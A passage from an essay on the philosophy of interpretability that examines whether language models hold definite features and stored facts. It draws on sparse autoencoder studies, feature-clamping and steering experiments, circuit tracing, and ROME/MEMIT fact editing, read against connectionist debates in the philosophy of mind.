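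On this view, a continuous circle would hold one token at a time, like the hand of a clock. The hand's horizontal and vertical positions don't count as two more tokens, because nobody reads the time from either alone. A clock with two hands has two tokens, because people can read the hour without looking at the minute hand.

Engels and colleagues' definition of irreducible features agrees with this for most examples, but it depends on the statistics of the text. If a model's texts were all about towns in Italy, a town's latitude would give some information about its longitude, because the country has a long, bent shape. Latitude and longitude would then no longer divide into independent parts, but as with the French dogs, a change of texts shouldn't merge two tokens. It seems better to ask what the later layers do. If one part of the model uses latitude without longitude (to guess the climate,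 say), then latitude is a token by itself, however closely the two are related in the text.

This also suggests how to tell a continuous token from a set of discrete ones. Gupta and colleagues ask for evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and have intermediate effects. A smooth curve drawn through a handful of averages is very weak evidence of a continuous token by that standard.

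### No definite set, or a poor instrument?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly advises researchers to present their latents as one valid decomposition among several. This is good advice about dictionaries, but it would go beyond the evidence as a claim about models, because decompositions that reconstruct activations equally well may not be equally good descriptions of what the model uses.

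Much of the disagreement between runs seems to come from the dictionary-learning method. Absorption hides a direction that is still present in the model. Spare latents differ from run to run even when the planted features are definite and the dictionary contains them. When four dictionary designs were applied to one layer of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.3% to 9.8%. Even in the least stable design, about half of the latents reappear in nearly every run, and these account for most of the dictionary's performance. That would be surprising if the model had no definite features.

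It is harder to attribute all of the instability to the method used to find features. Ten billion tokens of training didn't remove the unstable latents, and the dictionaries for Llama, the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, agreed least. Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't settle which latents to count as features, because an "Einstein" latent and its components can both be repeatable. The most plausible view is probably that a model has a definite core of common features, while the number of rarer ones depends partly on the researcher's choices. If so, there may be no exact number of features in a model, even though there is often an exact answer to whether a particular direction is one of them.

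Better dictionaries could change this assessment. A definite set of features would be more plausible if methods that work in different ways came to agree as they improved, including on rare features and across dictionary sizes, without anyone selecting latents for agreement. It would be more plausible still if changing one of the agreed directions had cleaner effects on the model than changing a mixture of them. It would be less plausible if several dictionaries were equally sparse, accurate and good at predicting the effects of such changes, but still disagreed.

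The most direct test would be to check whether later layers read particular directions in the subspace where dictionaries trained with different seeds differ. One could move the activation vector in many directions within that subspace and measure how the later layers respond, as Gupta and colleagues did around the weekday circle. If the response had sharp thresholds along particular directions, those would be the model's own features, and a dictionary that missed them would be wrong. If the later layers responded in the same way to every direction, the dictionaries would differ only in their choice of axes for the subspace, and none of them would have found the model's representational tokens there.

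## Experiments that change one feature at a time

Researchers already change activation vectors and measure how later layers respond, though they usually move the vector along the direction of one latent or a small group of latents with similar labels. These experiments bear on individual manipulability, the requirement that one item and its effects can be changed without changing the other items. Because the results depend on what the model does after the change, they provide evidence about use, which comparing dictionaries can't.

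### What a clamp changes

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamp a latent by encoding the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, setting the activity $a_i$ of one latent to a chosen value $c$, and decoding. They then add back the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$, which is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and run the rest of the model on the result. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the new vector is

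$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The copy and the error add up to the original vector, so clamping a latent only adds a multiple of its direction to that vector. For example, subtracting $3\mathbf{u}$ in the plane had the same effect as clamping "dog" at 0.

Leaving out the error could change the model's behaviour even with no feature clamped. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. At 65%, the error is typically about 0.6 times as long as the vector itself, measuring both from the average vector.

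But the error can also contain some of the feature the researcher wants to remove. The sparsity penalty pushes activities down, so a "dog" latent might have an activity of 2.5 when the feature's strength is 3. Clamping the latent at 0 would then leave 0.5 of "dog" in the vector. Absorption causes a worse failure. If the "starts with L" latent is off for "lion", clamping it at 0 changes nothing, although the model may still represent the first letter at full strength.

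Clamping one feature also shifts the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own. If two directions have a cosine of 0.03, adding 10 units along one shifts the reading along the other by 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. If features normally have a strength of about 1, this shift alone would not activate a later unit with a threshold of 0.5, so the clamp can still affect later computation only through the intended feature.

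Clamping one feature also produces false readings for others, and these become too large to ignore as the clamp gets stronger. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A clamp of 10 units therefore produces a typical false reading of 0.16, and a clamp of 100 produces 1.6, which is more than the reading of a feature that is present. Rescaling the vector doesn't help, because it shrinks the true and false readings alike. Features with related meanings often have larger cosines, so a strong clamp on "dog" would probably disturb "wolf" more than "roofing".

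Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires as part of her test for whether a model uses some information that an experiment change only that information. Her example is a language model that has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us". It correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This is much weaker evidence that the model was using that information if the change also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activation vector may encode.

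Harding therefore requires an intervention to reduce the information about one property while leaving the information about all others approximately as it was. She measures both with classifiers that the later layers could plausibly implement. In practice nobody can check every other property, and she expects researchers to relax the condition. The condition is still stricter than the checks used in most clamping experiments, which are whether the intended effect appeared and whether the text still makes sense.

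### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known clamped latent comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent's strongest activity is almost always on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it at ten times its highest recorded activity, at every position in the text, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have.

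Templeton and colleagues usually set a latent to between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum, and they typically had to go outside the observed range to get an interesting result. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as the same word fragment repeated forever. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large values are necessary because only one latent is changed at a time, whereas several related latents would normally be active together. This is plausible, but it means the clamped model is in a state it would never reach by itself. Grindrod calls this kind of steering somewhat artificial for the same reason.

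The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is also less certain than the demonstration suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming it after its strongest examples therefore gives false confidence in the label. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activity was less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks. Clamping the latent at ten times its maximum shows the effect of activity far above its normal range, but most of its activations are near the bottom of that range.

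A latent for errors in code provides better evidence. It is active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and on mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it at three times its maximum activation on a correct program for adding numbers, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it at −5 times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model predicted the correct program's output. When they also added another prompt symbol to the end of the input, the model rewrote the program without the bug, though this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

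The two clamps had opposite effects, and both effects fit the label. The model also still did the rest of the task, working out that 1 + 2 is 3, which a merely damaged model would be unlikely to do. However, the encoder can't produce negative activities, so it isn't clear what a value of −5 represents. It might mean "certainly no bug", or it might cancel the effects of other latents that respond to the bug.

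Templeton and colleagues also measured the effect of removing latents on two example prompts. A latent's activity correlated only weakly with the effect of removing it (about 0.12). Attribution, which estimates a latent's effect on the output without removing it, correlated much more strongly (0.81). So a latent can be strongly active, with a label that fits the text, and still contribute little to the output.

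### Comparisons with simpler directions

Researchers can steer a model without an autoencoder. They can average the activation vectors for texts about a concept, subtract the average for texts that aren't about it, and shift the model's activations in the direction of the difference.

Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts, using only a few example texts for each. Both methods worked for two concepts, and only the latents worked for the other five, including sycophancy and code errors. But they had chosen these seven because steering with latents had already succeeded, and they judged the results by eye. They also expected that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

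The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform autoencoders. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label the latents. Their results were close to the benchmark's reference for LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small number of added weights. Some of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong latent for a concept. However, the procedure loses part of the appeal of autoencoders, which were supposed to find concepts without supervision.

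None of these results settles whether latents are tokens, because a mixture of features can steer a model better than any of its parts. The best way to make a model write about French dogs may be to push along "dog" and "French" together, and a difference between averages automatically includes whatever else tends to accompany the concept. A latent could steer less well than such a mixture and still correspond to something that the model reads separately. The success of simple directions also makes the Golden Gate result weaker evidence, because if directions that aren't in any dictionary can have sensible effects too, a sensible effect isn't enough to show that a direction is one of the model's own.

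### From Texas to California

In a stronger kind of experiment, researchers predict how one particular change will affect a calculation. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

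Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps in a replacement model, a version of the original in which latents from a cross-layer transcoder replace some of the units. An autoencoder copies an activation vector, whereas a transcoder takes the vector at one layer and predicts what the model's units will contribute at that layer and later ones. This lets researchers trace how one latent affects another. They used 30 million latents and sorted the important ones for this sentence into groups by hand. In the replacement model, the "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, which combined with a "capital" group to produce "Austin". A shortcut also went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

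The replacement model is a rough copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that their best one for a small 18-layer model produced the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns (which control how information moves between positions in the text) and add error terms that correct every remaining difference. The error terms guarantee that the copy matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it may still reach the answer in a different way.

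For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues tested their account on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group, which they had identified by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence. The model then answered "Sacramento". They report similar swaps with other places, though places that aren't U.S. states needed a stronger intervention. They don't give a success rate for these swaps.

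The choice of examples also limits what one can conclude. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes. However, they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the changes, so they could not have relabelled a group to fit its effect.

The pattern of smaller effects supports the account too. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the latents for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital led it to give an answer that wasn't a capital. *ADAG* (2026) reports a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered a question about the same capital. These are the most likely first word fragments of its answer after steering some of the groups of units:

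| Label of the steered group | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| Not state capital tokens | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.8% |

Steering the first group made the model name the state instead of its capital. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group moved some probability to what look like other capitals ("Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City"), but Austin remained the most likely answer. This could mean the group wasn't very important, or that the model had another route to Austin, as Claude did. Alice's two reasons for going to the office raised the same difficulty. Many other groups in the Llama experiment, with labels about other states and their capitals, hardly affected the output.

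### Changing one part and keeping the rest

The Texas swap should leave the task of naming a capital unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues went further with prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They described the task as having three parts (the operation, the word and the language) and changed each separately.

Replacing the latents for "antonym" with latents for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the latents for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", also in the language of the prompt. The new latents in both cases came from English prompts. Replacing the latents that detect the language changed only the language of the answer.

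This is close to changing "dog" and leaving "French" in place, and it is the best evidence in these studies that a model's representations have independently alterable components. However, the "synonym" latents had to be about four times as active as in an ordinary prompt before the answer changed, and the reported experiment made them six times as active. Lindsey and colleagues also changed groups of latents, not single ones. If only the whole group has a clean effect, the group is a better candidate for a token than any latent in it.

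Arithmetic gives a more mixed result. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit along largely separate paths. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The first digit stayed the same both times, so the two parts of the answer can apparently be changed separately. The researchers were better at predicting which digit would change than what it would change to.

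The latents for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a list of academic references, where the model used a journal's volume number to predict the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with latents for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the same component had the same kind of effect in a text that didn't look like arithmetic. One would expect a real part of the model to recur in this way, and an intervention is better evidence of recurrence than similar vectors are.

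Lindsey and colleagues give a success rate for a different experiment, on rhyming poems. In about half of the poems they investigated, latents for a possible final word of a line were active before the model began writing it. The researchers injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" before the line began in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The model usually built a sensible line around the word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", instead of adding it to the line it would have written anyway. But it sometimes lost the rhyme, for example by ending a line with "green" after a line ending in "Claude". In one of the published examples, the "rabbit" latents produced a line ending in "hare", so they may represent the idea of the animal as well as the word.

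### Effects through unused pathways

A successful swap can still be misleading, because the intervention may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against methods that search for a direction with a desired effect.

Suppose that one layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 when the state is Texas and −1 when it is California, but no later layer reads it. Unit 2 is always 0, so the layer's vector is (1, 0) for Texas and (−1, 0) for California. Later layers do respond to unit 2, and the model would output "Austin" if it were positive and "Sacramento" if it were negative. Since unit 2 never changes, the model gets its answer from somewhere else.

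Now take the diagonal direction $\mathbf{m} = (0.707, 0.707)$. The reading along $\mathbf{m}$ is 0.707 for Texas and −0.707 for California, so it distinguishes the two states perfectly. To swap Texas for California along this direction, we change the reading from 0.707 to −0.707:

$$(1, 0) - 1.414\,\mathbf{m} = (0, -1).$$

Unit 2 is now at −1, and the model outputs "Sacramento". The direction carries the right information because of unit 1, and changing it has the right effect because of unit 2, but the model never uses the direction to represent the state. Removing the component along $\mathbf{m}$ wouldn't reveal this, because that gives (0.5, −0.5), which also disturbs unit 2.

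Two other checks would expose it. The first replaces the entire vector with the one for California, (−1, 0). This has no effect, and it would be very odd for part of a change to matter when the whole change doesn't. The second repeats the swap using only the part of the direction that later layers read. That part is unit 2, which is 0 for both states, so the swap again has no effect.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers some explanations that everyone would want to accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. They seem right about the definition. A network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that encodes it, so even a genuine feature's direction may have a part that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues'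 objection still shows that a direction can pass both a probing test and a swapping test without being a representation the model uses. In the example, we can tell this has happened because unit 2 never varies with the state.

Autoencoders are partly protected against this mistake because their training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do, so training doesn't select for directions with large effects. A latent that pointed along $\mathbf{m}$ would reconstruct the vectors for Texas and California worse than one that pointed along unit 1, because unit 2 never varies. But a researcher who tries many latents, strengths and layers and reports the best combination is again selecting for large effects. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, chose the range of layers in which suppressing a group had the largest effect on the output.

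Even when the direction is right, a strong clamp can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of latents write to and read from the same activation space, so almost all of them are connected to some degree, including pairs that are never active together on ordinary text. For a latent that prompts the model to name a game, many of the strongest connections were to latents with no obvious relation to games. These connections normally do nothing, but clamping a latent to ten times its maximum might send enough activity through some of them to have an effect.

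### Which controls help

The simplest control is to make an equally large change in a random direction. If that also changed the answer to "Sacramento", the swap would show only that the answer is easily disturbed. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any given direction. A more informative control is to swap in other features that should each have a distinct effect. If the latents for each of several states make the model answer with that state's capital, then damage to the model is a poor explanation.

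Another useful control is to make the same change at a different position. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and added "green" at each position in the poem, and found an effect only at the line break, where the planning latents are normally active. If the effect were due only to the strength of the intervention, it should have appeared at other positions too.

It is harder to require that clamps stay within a latent's normal range, because clamps at those strengths often have no visible effect. One reason may be that the latents capture only part of a feature. If a third of "California" is in the latents and the rest is in the reconstruction error, the latents have to be about three times as active as usual to supply the normal amount. In that case, a strong clamp could put the model into a fairly ordinary state. Researchers could check this by comparing the clamped vector with vectors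 from real sentences about California. If they differ greatly, or if later layers respond to them differently, the clamp probably hasn't produced an ordinary state.

Adding a feature shows what effects it can have, but removing it at its normal strength comes closer to showing what the model was using it for. Ameisen and colleagues usually went further than removal and reversed the sign of each latent's original activity. Changing a strength from 3 to −3 subtracts twice the original amount, so the effect may be larger than the feature's real contribution, although some overshoot makes sense if part of the feature is in the error. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so their results leave out any effects of changes in which words the model attends to.

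The most direct check for side effects would be to measure many other readings before and after the change, as Harding's condition requires. After replacing Texas with California, a researcher could check whether the model still represents the language of the sentence, its grammatical structure and the fact that the question is about a capital. Checking the final answer covers some of this, because "Sacramento" is an English word and a capital, but it misses any disturbance that would affect only a later sentence.

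### Control without a token

Even perfectly selective control of a feature wouldn't prove that the feature has a separate token. A black-and-white digital photograph is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Adding the same amount to every number moves the photograph along a single direction. The picture gets lighter, and the differences between pixels stay the same until some pixels reach pure white. Overall brightness can therefore be changed independently, and a slider in an editing program can move the photograph along that direction. But the file contains no separate item that stands for overall brightness, and it would be the same if nobody had invented the slider.

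If the photograph went to a machine that measured its average brightness and used the result to adjust a lamp, the machine would have a mechanism for reading that direction. There would then be a stronger case for calling the component a representation. A clamp shows that a researcher can pick out a direction in a model. Similarly, for that direction to count as explicit, some part of the model must also respond to it at ordinary strengths, on ordinary text, and largely ignore the features that share its units.

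The model's response to a clamp is some evidence that later layers use the feature, but later units respond at least slightly to a push in almost any direction. The antonym experiments are more convincing because the components recombined correctly. Latents from an English prompt changed the operation in a French one, and the later layers still supplied a French word. This is hard to explain unless those layers treat the operation and the language as separate inputs. If "physically distinct" means that components can be altered independently, these features meet the requirement fairly well. They still share their units with many other features, so the experiments give O'Brien and Opie no reason to count them as separate tokens.

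These changes last only as long as the clamp. When the researcher removes it, the model completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" again, because the clamp did not change the model's weights.

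## Studies of stored facts in the weights

The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas has to be somewhere in the model even when the model is processing a sentence about something else. People also hold most of their beliefs while not thinking about them. Ramsey and colleagues' example is the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, which most of their readers had held for years but had probably not used that day. They therefore reject the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activity in a network. Such a pattern lasts only while the network has the relevant input, and a network has at most one pattern at a time.

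Superposition weakens the second point, because one pattern can carry several features. But it can carry only a limited number at once, and people have far more beliefs than that. So even if every feature in a model's activations had its own token, whether each stored fact did too would still depend on the weights.

### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to judge whether 16 propositions were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output unit. Each proposition was coded as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true, such as "fish have scales", and six were false, such as "cats have gills". Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition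 and below 0.1 for every false one.

When the input is "dogs have fur", the four hidden units have activities of 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the network answers "true". Many weights contribute to this answer, and each also contributes to the network's answers for other propositions.

Network B learned the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Ramsey and colleagues report that the differences between A and B were many and widespread, and that none of them corresponded to the added proposition. They conclude that no part of such a network stores any particular proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a stored proposition helped produce a given answer.

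This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks usually start from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the same sixteen propositions would probably also differ in many places. It would be fairer to teach Network A one more proposition while changing its weights as little as possible.

The input code happens to make this easy because input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen original propositions. Changing the eight weights that connect these units to the hidden units therefore doesn't affect the network's outputs for those propositions. "Fish have eggs" turns on both units. Its other active input units are the same as those for "fish have fins", except that unit 14 is off. We can therefore copy unit 14's four weights to unit 9 and set unit 10's weights to zero. "Fish have eggs" then produces the same hidden activity as "fish have fins", and the network outputs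 "true". Restoring the eight old weights removes the new proposition.

So this network could store one proposition in a separate part, even if ordinary training doesn't put it there. This wouldn't work for "dogs have fur", because other propositions also use every one of its input units. Ramsey and colleagues admit that a network might have a hidden code in which propositions are functionally discrete, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They think their critics have to show that such a code is likely, not merely possible.

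Network A also gave correct answers about propositions it had never seen, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". It had apparently learned that what holds of dogs tends to hold of cats, so it didn't need a separate item for each fact about cats. Classical theories of mind also do without a separate token for every belief. According to Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, they don't posit enough data structures for everything a person believes, so they treat many beliefs as dispositions that derive from a smaller explicit core.

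### One item active, another idle

The argument of Ramsey and colleagues seems to need the further assumption that if the weights storing one item are active, every other item stored in those weights is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, reject this assumption and offer a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network, even though the representation is spread across it.

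The matrix $M$ from the first section, which turns "dog" into (1, 1) and "French" into (2, 1), shows how this is possible. Subtracting the "French" term gives

$$M - \mathbf{s}\mathbf{v}^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights have changed, but "dog" still produces (1, 1), and "French" now produces (0, 0). Even before the subtraction, the "French" term had no effect when the input was "dog". The two directions are orthogonal, so the term's contribution, $\mathbf{s}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})$, was zero. Both items were stored in the weights that processed "dog", but only one affected the output.

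Examples like this refute the general inference, but they don't show that Network A or a language model stores facts this way. They establish a possibility that Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded. An objection in the later debate is that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both causally discrete and distributed. One could make a similar complaint about $M$, since its terms are discrete and its weights are shared. I don't find it very damaging, because discrete terms in shared weights are what one would expect if a component of a sum can be a token.

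Egan argues that the mistake is to infer that something has no causal role because it has no separate part. She points out that a gene can cause sickle cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that realises it isn't a significant unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could have its own effects without being a separate item in the description of a network's weights.

Andy Clark proposed that a stored belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when either of two beliefs could have produced the same result, as with Inspector Clouseau's two grounds for thinking that the butler was lying. In $M$, we can calculate what each term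 contributes to the output without imagining its removal. The output of a network with nonlinear units doesn't divide so neatly into separate contributions.

Real networks also store far more than two associations, and the weights hold all of them at once, whereas sparsity means that only a few features are active in an activation vector at a time. Suppose a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights stores 10,000 associations between random directions of length 1. For any one input, the other associations together add a vector about 3.2 times as long as the correct output. But this vector points in a roughly random direction, so it changes the dot product with the correct output, which would otherwise be 1, by only about 0.1. A reader that checks for particular outputs can still find the right one. Subtracting one association would hardly affect the others. A layer can therefore store ten times as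 many associations as it has dimensions, and each can still be read individually and changed almost independently, at least if their directions are effectively random.

### Writing a new fact into a layer

Researchers can test this on language models by trying to change one fact. Meng and colleagues introduced an influential method, ROME, in 2022. They treated one of a layer's weight matrices as a memory that associates keys with values, much as $M$ associates directions with outputs. The key $\mathbf{k}$ is the activity that reaches the matrix when the model processes a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is the output that the matrix then produces. To change the fact, they find a new value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that leads the model to give the new answer, and then update the weights:

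$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k})\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k})^{T}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k})^{T}\mathbf{k}}.$$

The first bracket is the difference between the target value and the layer's current output. The rest of the formula determines which inputs receive this correction. The key $\mathbf{k}$ receives all of it, and the matrix $C$, the sum of $\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{T}$ over many keys, helps keep the total effect on other keys small. The update has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The "French" term in $M$ has the same form.

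Suppose we want $M$ to respond to "French" with (2, 3) instead of (2, 1), and the known keys are "dog", "French" and "plural". The edit gives exactly the right output for "French", but it also changes the output for "dog" from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.59) and the output for "plural" from (−0.4, 0.2) to about (−0.4, −0.53). Making the correction along the "French" direction itself would have left "dog" unchanged, but the second number for "plural" would have fallen to −1. With three keys in a plane, some change to the other outputs is unavoidable, and the method makes the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

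Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edit did more than replace one word in one sentence, because the model also produced answers that fitted the new location, such as that a person walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate.

A clean edit shows that the layer can hold a separate correction. It is much weaker evidence about how the model stored the old fact, and it doesn't show that the fact had a token of its own. The formula uses only the layer's current output for the key, so it doesn't require locating the old association. Similarly, an erratum slip that reads "for Paris, read Berlin" can change where a book's readers believe the Eiffel Tower is, even if the book mentions the location on ten different pages or only implies it.

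### Facts that should change together

An edit that changes only one fact wouldn't always be desirable. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin should also change the country it is in. Egan notes that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also loses the belief that he unplugged something, and the belief that nobody can reach him by phone. She therefore doubts that people can gain or lose beliefs strictly one at a time.

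A rank-one edit can cause such changes in two ways. Later layers may compute the consequences, as they presumably did with the Brandenburg Gate. The model retrieves "Berlin" for the tower and then uses what it has stored about Berlin. Or a related question may produce a key that overlaps with the edited one, so that the edit partly applies to that question too.

Editing where a model places the Eiffel Tower may not change every answer that depends on the tower's location. A question about the sights of Paris may produce a key for Paris instead of one for the tower. If the model stored the association from Paris to the tower separately, an ideal edit would leave it in place, and the model could put the tower in both cities. A person would regard these as one fact, but the model would have two stored items. To count stored items, researchers would have to distinguish facts that change because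 the model infers them from the edited fact, facts that fail to change because the model also stores them elsewhere, and facts that change only because their keys happen to overlap with the edited one.

Budding uses fact editing to argue that language models have tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. For a system to have tacit knowledge of a rule, its behaviour must fit the rule, and a structure inside the system must cause that behaviour. A classifier that labels pictures of cats correctly might be using their pointed ears or their slit pupils, and its correct answers alone don't show which. Explicit knowledge requires more than tacit knowledge, and Budding thinks neural networks lack it, partly because their individual weights don't correspond one-to-one to rules.

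That reason is a version of the demand for different places, and "dog" and "French" would fail that demand in $M$ even though either can be deleted without the other. Budding also allows for a second way of drawing the line. A rule that only special tools can reveal is tacit in the sense that nobody can simply read it off the network, but it is explicit in another sense if one could in principle describe and interpret the structure that encodes it. An association that researchers could isolate as a term in the weights would be explicit in this second sense, however hard it was to find.

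### What happens after many edits

Single edits can work well, but Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge in Superposition* that models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or its successor MEMIT. They attribute this failure to overlap between stored facts.

Their argument starts from the editing formula. If we edit the fact with key $\mathbf{k}_i$, the output for another key $\mathbf{k}_j$ changes by the same correction multiplied by

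$$p(\mathbf{k}_i,\mathbf{k}_j) = \frac{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_i)^{T}\mathbf{k}_j}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_i)^{T}\mathbf{k}_i}.$$

In the plane, this overlap was 0.29 between "French" and "dog", and −0.37 between "French" and "plural". If it were zero for every pair, editing one fact would never disturb another. Otherwise each new edit adds some interference to the original facts and to all earlier edits, so the first edit accumulates the most interference and the last has none.

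Hu and colleagues measured the overlap in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families, and found it in every layer they examined. Most overlaps were very close to zero, but a few were much larger than expected from a bell curve. Larger models had smaller overlaps. They conclude that models tend to store facts at right angles but use superposition when they run out of room, and that this superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

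Some of this overlap is mathematically unavoidable. If the keys used to compute $C$ outnumber the layer's dimensions, their overlaps can't all be zero. For the "French" key, the squares of the two overlaps add up to 0.22, and no other matrix in place of $C$ could make that sum smaller. A language model produces far more distinct keys than any layer has dimensions, so some overlap would exist even if the model stored very few facts. With many keys, the typical overlap in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same as for random directions. This also gives a simpler explanation of why larger models have less overlap.

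The typical overlap is also rather small, and would be about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Hu and colleagues expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but they also find that overlaps average zero, so positive and negative contributions should partly cancel. If they cancelled as random numbers do, 100 edits would disturb a typical fact by about a tenth of the size of one edit, which hardly seems enough to ruin a model.

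The few large overlaps could do much more harm, especially if a run of edits concerns related subjects. Other causes may also contribute. For example, the derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, which holds if researchers edit a single layer, since the keys come from earlier parts of the model. MEMIT edits several layers, so an edit in one layer can change the keys that reach the next. Researchers could separate these explanations by using the formula to predict which facts a series of edits should damage most, then checking whether the model loses those facts first.

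Because stored facts overlap, how independently they can be altered is a matter of degree, as it was for features that interfere. The degree depends heavily on the network's size. Network A had only four hidden units for sixteen propositions. Editing the weights between those units and the output in this way would involve a typical overlap of about 0.45 or more, compared with 0.01 in the larger layer. Almost any memory that small would be badly entangled, so Ramsey and colleagues' example is a poor guide to how entangled facts are in a language model.

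### Dividing the weights into components

Editing adds something to the weights, while other researchers have tried to find out what the weights already contain by dividing them into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that because training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, it is natural to look for them there as well as in the activations.

Braun and colleagues proposed the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list and looks for components of the same length that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank.

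For a given input, the method estimates each component's effect on the output, keeps a fixed number of the most important components, and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It needs a lot of memory, because each component takes up as much as the whole network. Even on toy networks, it recovered the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance.

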